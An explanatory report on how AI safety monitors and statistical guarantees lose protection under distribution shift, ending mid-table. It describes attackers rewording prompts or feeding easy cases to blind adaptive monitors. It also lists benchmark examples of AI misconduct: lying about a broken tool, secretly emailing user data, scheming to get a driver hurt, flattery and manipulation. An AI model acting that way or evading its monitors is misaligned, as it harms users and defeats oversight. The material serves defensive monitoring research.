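# Safety mechanisms that depend on a predictable world

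## What a safeguard assumes, and what it means to degrade

A safeguard for an AI system is anything that keeps the system's mistakes, or people's misuse of it, from doing harm. Some safeguards are programs, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that watches a model and raises an alarm, or a rate limit that caps how many actions an account may take in an hour. A safeguard can also be a person who reads alerts or a rule that makes a driverless car pull over when its software cannot interpret the road. Developers test these measures before release, on data they collected and against attacks they thought of. The system then runs for months or years in conditions that the tests did not cover.

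The gap between testing and use is hard to close. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most tests before release take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the dynamics of real use. More training data can only partly close the gap. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the world keeps changing, so an AI agent may eventually meet a situation that was not possible when its developers trained it.

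### Guarantees with a condition attached

A safety guarantee has the form "if the assumption holds, harm stays below this level". Researchers who generate control software automatically from a specification write this as a logical implication, Ass → Gua, where Ass is the assumption about the environment and Gua is the behavior the system must guarantee. An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so once the assumption fails, the system satisfies its specification whatever it does.

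*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If one plane too many arrives, a program that stops serving every plane still meets its specification, although it would obviously be better to ignore the extra plane or answer all of them a little more slowly. Bloem and colleagues want small violations of the assumption to cause only small violations of the guarantee.

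*Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) makes this demand exact by using a logic with five truth values instead of two. An assumption such as "this condition holds at every step" can be true always, true from some point onwards, true infinitely often, true at least once, or never true. The system meets its specification in full only if its guarantee ranks at least as high on that scale as the assumption does. So if the environment violates the assumption for a while and then stops, the system may also fail for a while, but not forever. The scale does not limit the quantities that matter for a safeguard, which are how long the failure lasts and how much harm happens during it.

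The same condition applies to machine-checked proofs. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) proves safety properties of layered AI systems with the proof assistant Lean, and stresses that such a proof covers only the properties in the specification, under its stated assumptions. For systems that learn from data, engineers write many of the assumptions into an "operational design domain", a description of the system and the environment it will work in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the limits of an operational design domain with a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. Chinese signs are outside the detector's domain, but it may still misread a rare European sign within the domain because the training images hardly covered that sign.

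Most safeguards for AI rest on one or more of three assumptions.

- The distribution is stable: inputs in use come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the inputs in testing. Conformal prediction, a statistical method with a guaranteed error rate, depends on a version of this.
- The threat model is known: the harms, actors and methods that turn up are ones on the designers' list. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, hold that nobody can know the full set of harmful intents in advance, so every such list is incomplete and test results probably overstate real safety.
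- The monitor is calibrated: a suspicion score of 7 out of 10 means today what it meant when somebody chose the alarm threshold.

The assumptions tend to fail together, because developers calibrate a monitor on a sample of traffic and the calibration holds only while traffic resembles that sample. Developers also do not always write the assumptions down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of companies' published safety policies, criticises one policy for acknowledging that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) need many assumptions but not specifying them. For automated monitoring, the review itself suggests assumptions such as that the model's written reasoning is honest and that the model does not collude with its monitor.

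### Ways the world can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system's developers built or tested it on and the data it meets in use. Let x be an input, such as a message, and y its correct label, such as "harmful" or "harmless". The joint probability of the two can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines the first three kinds of shift below by which factor changes while its paired factor stays fixed. The other three entries describe where a shift comes from, and any of them can change several factors at once.

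- New inputs, or covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not. Somebody trains a camera system on daytime images and then uses it at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pixels are different.
- New proportions, or prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. In winter a doctor sees more influenza, though each case looks the way it did in summer.
- A new relation between input and harm, or concept shift: p(y | x) changes and p(x) does not. A legislature bans a medicine, and a parcel that customs officers rightly let through last week is now contraband.
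- An opponent who adapts. Fraudsters who see their payments blocked try smaller sums, or other shops. Plaut counts jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get past a model's refusals, as an adversarial form of distribution shift. Average accuracy is a poor guide here, because the opponent goes looking for the cases where the safeguard is weakest.
- A more capable model. A cupboard latch that defeats a two-year-old may not defeat a five-year-old. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case name the model version and capability level beyond which it ceases to hold, and that updates or jumps in capability trigger a new assessment.
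- Many events with one cause. A hailstorm brings an insurer thousands of claims in a night. Each claim is ordinary, but the insurer hired staff for accidents that happen independently of one another. Waymo's requests for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout belong here.

The speed of a change matters as much as its kind. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines the width of a drift as the distance in a data stream between the point where a change begins and the point where it is complete. An abrupt change has zero width, while slow drift has a large width. Slow drift gives developers time to take fresh samples and adjust, though they may not check for it. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraudsters who change their techniques over months and degrade a detection model without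 any immediate sign.

A regime change is a lasting, often abrupt change in how the world produces data, threats or workloads, after which past frequencies no longer help predict future ones. The standard example, also used in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), is the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A sudden change is not a regime change if past data can predict it. Fraud jumps every year around Black Friday, for example, but developers can plan for the next jump because last year's data include the previous one.

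### One monitor and one team of reviewers

Most monitors give each interaction a score and produce an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. The false positive rate is the share of harmless interactions that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the operator usually picks the threshold that gives the highest recall without producing more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

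Suppose a company's model holds 1,000,000 conversations a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the reviewers can read 12,000 alerts a day. The monitor flags 9 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. The reviewers read every alert and find all 9 flagged harmful conversations.

Only about one alert in 1,100 is real, even though the monitor is rather good, because harm is rare (its base rate is low). Breast screening shows a milder form of the same effect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites the textbook case of a test with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of the positive results are correct. Misuse in the monitor's case is much rarer than that 1%, so false alarms fill nearly the whole queue, and harmless traffic determines the workload.

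Now the harmless traffic changes. Perhaps a new group of customers uses the model for security work, and their ordinary questions score higher than ordinary questions used to. Because the threshold stays the same, the false positive rate rises to 5%, which produces about 50,000 alerts. Reviewers read 24% of them, and if they pick at random, they find on average about 2 of the 9 harmful conversations.

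| False positive rate | Alerts per day | Share read | Harmful cases found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100% | 9 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 60% | 5.4 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 40% | 3.6 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 24% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 12% | 1.1 |

The monitor's recall is 90% in every row, but the combined recall of the monitor and its reviewers falls from 90% to about 22% at a 5% false positive rate. The team would find nothing on roughly one day in twelve. The last row is plausible, since Pramod and colleagues score monitors at false positive rates of up to 10%, a common limit for a benchmark but far too high for this company.

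Reviewers will do better starting with the highest scores than picking at random, as long as harmful conversations still score above the new harmless ones. The shift makes that uncertain. The company could also raise the threshold until the queue fits the reviewers' capacity, but this would lower recall.

Something close to this happened in American hospitals in 2020. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at a fixed threshold. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The University of Michigan paused the system after nurses complained of too many alerts. Wong and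 colleagues did not measure accuracy. Many of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average, but even correct alerts go unanswered when nurses have no time for them.

### Four questions about a failing safeguard

A safeguard degrades gracefully if, when its assumption fails, it loses protection gradually and visibly and the harm stays bounded. An evaluator can test for this by checking how fast protection falls as conditions move further from the assumption, whether the operator can see the loss, whether the safeguard fails open or closed, and how long recovery takes.

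In the example, protection does not fall until the false positive rate reaches 1.2%, where the alerts fill the reviewers' day. Beyond that point, it falls in inverse proportion to the number of alerts, so doubling the alerts halves the number of harmful cases found. This is a fairly gentle decline. A safeguard with no spare capacity would start to lose protection as soon as the false positive rate rose, and one that crashed under overload would lose all protection at 1.2%.

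The overload is also easy to see by counting alerts, but a drop in recall is not. If harmful users change their wording and recall falls from 90% to 20%, the monitor flags 2 harmful conversations instead of 9, and the daily total falls from about 10,009 alerts to about 10,002, which would not show on a chart of alert volume. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* notes that detecting a change in the relation between input and label typically requires labelled data. Here, that means people reading conversations the monitor did not flag, and they would have to read about 125,000 on average to find one missed case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, asks designers to record for each monitored condition the assumption behind it, the signal that the assumption no longer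 holds, the required response and the deadline for that response. Such a record would be useful for software monitors too, though for some assumptions it would have to say that no signal exists yet.

A safeguard fails open if it lets things through when it is unsure or broken, and fails closed if it blocks them. The overloaded review team fails open, because an unread alert stops nobody. Failing closed can block legitimate users. On 18 November 2025 a faulty data file reached the bot detector of Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites. The file listed the traits that the detector uses to tell programs from people. The software had room for 200 traits, normally used about 60, and received more than 200. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that the newer version of the software crashed and visitors got error pages,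 whether or not they were human. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people.

In its repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare concluded that a broken bot detector should not stop traffic by default. Cloudflare (2026) reported that by May 2026 its systems would fall back on the last working file where they could, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on which did less damage. The bot detector would fail open, but a monitor on an AI agent that can send out private files may well need to fail closed, since nobody can recall the files once they are sent. Even then, the operator has to weigh the legitimate work that stops, the chance that an attacker will trigger the block on purpose, and the temptation for staff to switch off a safeguard that keeps losing them a day's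 work.

An automated test caught the problem at Cloudflare within minutes, but recovery took hours. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Core traffic was largely restored by 14:30 UTC, three hours after the alarm, and the last services by 17:06. The company's own access controls kept staff from using tools they needed for the repair. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check that was also down.

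A review team recovers more slowly than a network. At a 5% false positive rate, about 38,000 alerts go unread each day, or 266,000 in a week. If the company then recalibrates the monitor and the rate returns to 1%, the team can review about 2,000 alerts a day beyond the new ones, so clearing the week's backlog takes more than four months.

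## Conformal prediction, a guarantee that assumes the future resembles the past

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error on the output of any predictive model. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and the user chooses how often the set may miss the correct one. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The method suits neural networks because the chosen error rate holds for any model, however poor. A bad model just produces larger sets. The one condition, roughly, is that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Few safeguards have such a clear condition, and statisticians have worked out how much the error rate can rise when it fails.

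### From scores to a prediction set

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in four steps.

1. Train a model on one part of the data and keep the rest aside as a calibration set of n cases.
2. Choose a score that is large when an answer fits badly with the model's prediction. For a model that predicts a number, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the answer. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the label.
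3. Compute the score of the correct answer in each calibration case and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where α is the error rate the user will tolerate and the brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
4. For a new case, put into the prediction set every answer whose score is at most q.

Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a reviewer will need for a case. On nine past cases it was wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11 and 20 minutes. With a tolerance of 20%, k is ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth score, 11 minutes. If the program predicts 30 minutes for the next case, the prediction set runs from 19 to 41 minutes. With a tolerance of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method would return a set containing every possible answer. A 5% tolerance needs at least 19 calibration cases.

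The method works the same way for a classifier. If q is 0.7, the set includes every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns a message a 90% probability of being harmless, the set is {harmless}. If it assigns 60% to harmless and 40% to harmful, the set contains both labels, and an operator could use that as a signal to ask a person.

### Exchangeability and the ranking argument

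The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A tutorial on conformal prediction*, illustrate this with two coin tosses, which are exchangeable if heads-then-tails is as probable as tails-then-heads. Independent draws from one source are always exchangeable, but the method does not require independence. If somebody picks a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it twice, the tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because the first gives a clue about the coin's bias.

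The proof of the guarantee takes a few lines. Put the score of the new case's correct answer in line with the n calibration scores. If all n + 1 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. The prediction set misses the correct answer only if the new score is larger than q, which means that it ranks above place k. With no ties among the scores, therefore,

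P(the set contains the correct answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example this is 8/10, exactly the 80% the user asked for. Rounding up can push the figure above the target, but by less than 1/(n + 1). The argument depends only on the assumption that the new case was equally likely to be anywhere in the line, not on how the model works or what the data look like.

Statisticians call this probability coverage. It is an average over all cases, so it can hide failures on rare harms. For the company with 1,000,000 conversations a day, 10 of them harmful, a classifier that always returned the set {harmless} would have 99.999% coverage, so a 95% guarantee is compatible with missing every harmful conversation. The company can limit the miss rate among harmful conversations by calibrating on those alone, but it then needs a collection of them that resembles future ones. It cannot demand 95% coverage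 for each individual input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier proofs that any method that achieved this for all data would give infinitely long intervals on average wherever inputs vary continuously.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Exchangeability is hard to defend for a language model in use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the reasons: prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, tools create feedback loops, and model updates may shift the responses.

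The possible damage depends on how far the new distribution lies from the old one. The usual measure is total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event A:

TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If 2% of messages used to contain computer code and 12% do now, the distance is at least 0.10. It is larger if the probability of some other event changed by more.

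Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, turned this into a limit on lost coverage. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new case and calibration case i have changed places. Then

lost coverage ≤ (1 / (n + 1)) · Σ TV(Z, Zⁱ), summed over i = 1 to n

The ranking argument still nearly holds if nobody could detect the swap from the data, and coverage can fall further as the swap becomes easier to detect. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the scores. Under this bound, a change in a feature that doesn't affect the model's errors doesn't lower the guaranteed coverage, however large the change is. For independent cases, each term in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

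The bound is simpler when all the calibration data come from one distribution, P, and the new traffic comes from another, Q. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that the lost coverage is then at most TV(P, Q), without the factor of 2, because the probability that the score is larger than q can differ between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q).

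Suppose the target is a 5% error rate and a tenth of the traffic starts to come from a new regime. The distance between old and new traffic is at most 0.1, so the error rate can reach about 15%. If the sets miss every case from the new regime, the error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, close to that limit. The bound of Barber and colleagues is looser, at about 24% here, because it also covers gradual drift.

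| Share of traffic from the new regime | Worst error rate, 5% target | Worst error rate, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the shift. The shift adds to the error rate instead of multiplying it, so the relative increase is largest for strict targets, as the right-hand column shows. At a target of 0.1%, a shift in 1% of traffic can raise the error rate to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

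Corrupt calibration data does much less harm. Barber and colleagues show that if a share ε of the calibration data is corrupt, the new traffic is clean and cases are independent, the error rate is at most α/(1 − ε), where α is the target error rate. With a 5% target and a tenth of the calibration data corrupt, the bound is 5.6%.

Coverage can fall well short of its target on real data when exchangeability fails. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, using a close relative of the split method and a 90% target. Average coverage was 85.2%, and it was lower for a long stretch in the middle, when transfers became noisier. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which restores exchangeability, coverage rose to 89.9%. In another test, they calibrated on American counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the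 change in Democratic votes between 2016 and 2020 in the rest of the country. Coverage there was 74.3%.

Correia and Louizos report a far worse case from ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added fog, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Coverage fell from a target of 90% to about 79% at the mildest level, 59% at the middle one and 30% at the worst. The average prediction set grew only from 2.7 labels at the mildest level to 3.3 at the worst, where keeping 90% coverage would have taken about 339 labels per set. Protection therefore fell gradually as the shift grew, but an operator watching the size of the sets would have seen almost no sign of it. Measuring the loss directly would have required correct labels for the new cases.

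### Reweighting the old cases

If the operator knows how the inputs have changed, it is possible to repair the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues do this for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, counts each calibration score in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old(x) is how common an input like x was in the calibration data and p_new(x) is how common it is now.

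The operator needs the ratio to know which calibration cases to count more, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 10% of calibration questions were about medicine, and the correct answer scored above q in 14% of those and 4% of the others. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%. If medical questions then rise to 40% of traffic, the error rate becomes 0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 4% = 8%. The medical questions themselves are no different, but the old threshold was set when they were only 10% of the data. The ratio is 40/10 = 4 for medical questions and 60/90 = 2/3 for the rest. Weighting each calibration score by its ratio gives the calibration set the same mix as the new traffic, and the operator can then raise q until the weighted error rate is back at 5%.

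Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases. When they resampled the test cases so that certain values of two features became more common, coverage fell to 82.2%, while the intervals stayed the same length. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%.

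In practice the operator doesn't know the true weights, but can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since the odds it gives to "new" are proportional to the ratio. This requires new inputs but not their correct answers. It worked on the wing data, with 91.0% coverage, but those data had only five features. On the worst ImageNet-C images, Correia and Louizos found that estimated ratios raised coverage only from 30% to 48%. Their own method, which learns weights from the scores instead, reached 84%, but its sets contained an average of 266 labels each.

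Weighting cannot correct some shifts, even when the weights are exact. If a kind of input never occurred in the calibration data, as happens after a regime change, its ratio is infinite and there is no old case to count more often. If a law turns harmless requests into harmful ones, the relation between input and answer changes, but the ratio corrects only for changes in the inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a case specific to groups of language models. Developers calibrate a model while it answers alone, then deploy it where it reads other models' answers first. Those answers influence its own and therefore change its scores. Because the questions are the same as before, every ratio is 1 and weighting has no effect.

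Barber and colleagues avoid the ratio by giving older cases less weight. With ρ a number slightly below 1, a case from j steps ago gets weight ρʲ. If the world changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the lost coverage is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.99, this limit is 37 percentage points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300. In the electricity test, these weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. They give no protection at the moment of change, and recovery takes a few hundred cases with known answers. In calm periods, they shrink the effective sample, because old data that are still good count for little. Barber and colleagues say that no method can guarantee coverage for a new case from a distribution unlike anything in the data without further assumptions.

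### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

Another approach gives up on describing the shift and reacts to mistakes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the working error tolerance α(t) move after every prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, err(t) is 1 if the set at step t missed the correct answer and 0 if not, and γ controls how much α(t) changes at each step. A miss lowers α(t), which makes the next set larger. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

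This rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumption about the data at all. After T steps, the difference between the average error rate and the target is at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

The proof first shows that α(t) stays within γ of the range from 0 to 1. If α(t) drops below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so α(t) rises again. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so α(t) falls. Adding up the updates shows that the net change in α(t) equals γ times the sum of the differences between target and error. Because that change is limited, dividing by Tγ gives the bound.

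The bound tightens slowly. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps, so a system with a 10% target could still have an average error rate of 28%. After 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.018 and the highest possible average error rate is just under 12%. A larger γ tightens the bound faster but makes the prediction sets swing between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it gave fairly stable results in their tests.

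The rule did well in those tests. One used forecasts of the daily volatility of share prices, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis. During the crisis, coverage fell far below the 90% target with a fixed tolerance, but the adaptive rule kept it close. Another test used data from the 2020 American presidential election, with counties reporting from east to west. Coverage dropped sharply at each change of timezone with the fixed tolerance, but not with the adaptive rule. However, these figures are averages over about two years of trading days or 300 counties, which can hide short periods of poor coverage.

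The guarantee is also weak because it covers only the average error rate. Suppose a stretch of easy cases produces 800 successes in a row. The error rate is then below target, so the rule raises α(t) from 0.1 to 0.5, which makes the sets much smaller. Then the world changes so that only a set with every possible answer would be correct. The rule needs 112 consecutive misses to bring α(t) below 0. The error rate over all 912 steps is 12%, close to the 10% target, yet every error falls in the last 112 steps. This may be tolerable for a weather forecaster, but it is a serious gap in a safeguard against misuse, especially as an attacker could send the easy cases on purpose. If the new conditions last, the rule meets its target from then on mostly by giving sets that contain every answer, which are of no use to the user. It gives about nine of these for each miss.

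The rule also needs err(t), which requires the correct answer after every prediction. Share prices and vote counts arrive on schedule, but somebody has to read a conversation to find out whether it was harmful, and the company's reviewers never see the conversations that its monitor did not flag. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers as an open problem. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) takes up the problem for safety monitoring, where human labels may be costly. Its test case is a small classifier that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained on plainly worded prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on versions that people or programs had reworded to evade a safeguard. An operator would want the threshold to adapt when accuracy falls like this, but a person would have to label the prompts first.

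### Calibrated alarms for language models

The same ranking logic can set a monitor's alarm threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's output at each step as it is generated. A separate verifier model scores each step for safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold λ. The operator can then stop the output or call a person.

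To choose λ, Schirmer and colleagues take calibration outputs with known labels and find the highest threshold that keeps false alarms within a tolerance ε. With 99 safe outputs and a tolerance of 5%, the threshold may flag at most 4 of them, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. The extra 1 stands for the new output, as in the ranking argument. This version keeps the false alarm rate within ε on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version keeps the rate within ε for all but a small, chosen share of calibration sets, but its threshold is lower and catches fewer unsafe outputs. The operator can instead calibrate on unsafe outputs to limit missed detections, and accept whatever false alarm rate results. Schirmer and colleagues know of no other monitoring tool for language models with a guarantee on missed detections.

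They compared their two versions with e-valuators, a more complex design that runs a statistical test throughout monitoring. After each step, an e-valuator estimates whether the scores so far look more like those of a failed output or a successful one. The first experiment used mathematics problems, which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved correctly 90% of the time and Mistral-7B 26%. The monitors had to flag wrong solutions while the model was still writing them. False alarms stayed within the tolerance, except with one type of e-valuator, which exceeded it on Mistral's solutions at tolerances of 5% and 10%. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions in some settings, but much later. The simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through the solution, which saves computing time and limits how much of a wrong solution the user sees.

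A second experiment tested the monitors on harmful content. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the verifier had been trained for this task, and the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs. On longer conversations in which testers tried to provoke a model from Anthropic, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, and the monitors caught fewer than 80%. False alarms stayed within the tolerance on both. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor with a poor verifier can meet it and still miss too many harmful outputs to be useful. Schirmer and colleagues saw the same effect when they replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in each word, which the model already produces. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught dropped from over 90% to around 50%.

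They note that the monitor inherits the weaknesses of its verifier, including any weakness against deliberate attack, and that a single threshold for all steps doesn't account for scores that may drift as an output gets longer. The guarantee is also limited by their assumption that the calibration data are exchangeable with the data in use. The experiments calibrate and test on the same kind of data, so they show that the guarantee works when this assumption holds.

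Suppose the company with a million conversations a day has calibrated its monitor to a 1% false alarm rate. Its traffic then shifts, so that a tenth of the harmless conversations come from new customers whose messages the verifier always scores as suspicious. The false alarm rate rises to 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%, and at that rate the company's overloaded reviewers find only about one harmful conversation a day.

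A guarantee on missed detections is even more fragile, because it depends only on the harmful conversations. If all ten people with harmful aims switch to a new way of wording their requests, the distance between old and new harmful conversations can be 1, even though the distance between old and new traffic as a whole would be no more than 0.00001. At a distance of 1, the guarantee no longer limits the rate of missed detections.

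## Guard models and anomaly detectors facing failures nobody foresaw

A guard model is a classifier that developers train on labelled examples to judge whether a prompt or response is unsafe. It works best on harms that resemble those examples, so new kinds of harm are a particular problem. An anomaly detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, needs no examples of harm. It measures how much a conversation differs from a reference collection, in the hope that an unforeseen failure will at least look unusual.

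In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested guard models and anomaly detectors, separately and together, on their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Adding anomaly detectors to a guard model raised average recall from 39% to about 45%, but the best combinations also flagged nearly every harmless conversation in an unfamiliar language.

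### Training monitors on restricted data

Commercial guard models are hard to test on unforeseen failures because their developers have already trained them on a vast collection of known ones. A tester would first have to discover several new kinds of failure, and developers would probably add those to the next model's training data. It is also unclear what counts as unfamiliar because, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes, language models learn from such broad collections of web text.

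Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors and leaving some known failures out of the training data. They started with pretrained models from Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They then trained these as guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The pretraining data surely included web text about lying and insecure code, but Feng and colleagues argue that a model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly in later training. To check whether the held-out failures had leaked into the guard models' training data, they had another model search samples of it for each failure's defining trait. It reported matches in less than 5% of the samples for every failure except one, which had 7.8%, and most of the matches were false positives.

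The seven held-out failures are:

- Jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a letter-substitution code.
- Deception about missing or broken tools. In one conversation, the function that should create a playlist returns an error, and the model tells the user that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls. A user asks whether 17 is a prime number. Before answering, the model emails the user's conversation log and profile data to somebody, and never mentions it.
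- Insecure code, such as a web page through which an attacker could slip commands into a database.
- Scheming, where the model's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it. One model plans to coax an angry driver into a calming walk along the roadside, where a car might hit them.
- Extreme sycophancy, where the model flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
- Controlling behaviour, where the model nudges the user towards harmful or compromising acts, such as lying to a shop to get a refund.

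An eighth set contains 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but safe text. Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations, then measured its recall on each type of failure.

### How the detectors measure strangeness

The first detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens, the usual formula is

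perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict safe conversations only, so text unlike those conversations should have a higher perplexity. The method's weakness is that it averages over the whole conversation. If every token in a 200-token conversation has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lowering the probability of 5 tokens to 1/1,000 raises the perplexity only to 4.6, while lowering the probability of half the tokens to 1/40 raises it to 12.6. Perplexity is therefore better at detecting a reply full of flattery than a single false sentence about a playlist.

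The second detector uses the guard model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it reads a conversation. Feng and colleagues took the activations at the last token and calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ over the safe training conversations. The covariance matrix records how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation with activations z is

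d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

A real model has thousands of activations, but suppose it had only two, one tracking the length of the question and the other the length of the answer. Both are scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because long questions usually get long answers. A long question with a long answer, at (2, 2), and a long question with a short answer, at (2, −2), are the same straight-line distance from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because the second combination hardly ever occurs in the reference data. The method treats the reference data as one roughly elliptical cloud, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, lists this among the method's main limitations.

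The third detector takes the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. If the models disagree about a strange conversation, at least one score should be high. For the fourth, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to follow general instructions, without safety examples. They then prompted each model to rate how well a conversation follows a written set of principles, or how certain it is of that judgement.

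To combine a guard model with an anomaly detector, they added the two scores:

S = S(guard) + λ · S(anomaly)

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations. The tuning therefore did not use the held-out failures, which would also be unavailable in real use.

### Recall by type of failure

The table gives recall for monitors built on the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters.

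| Type of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or broken tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
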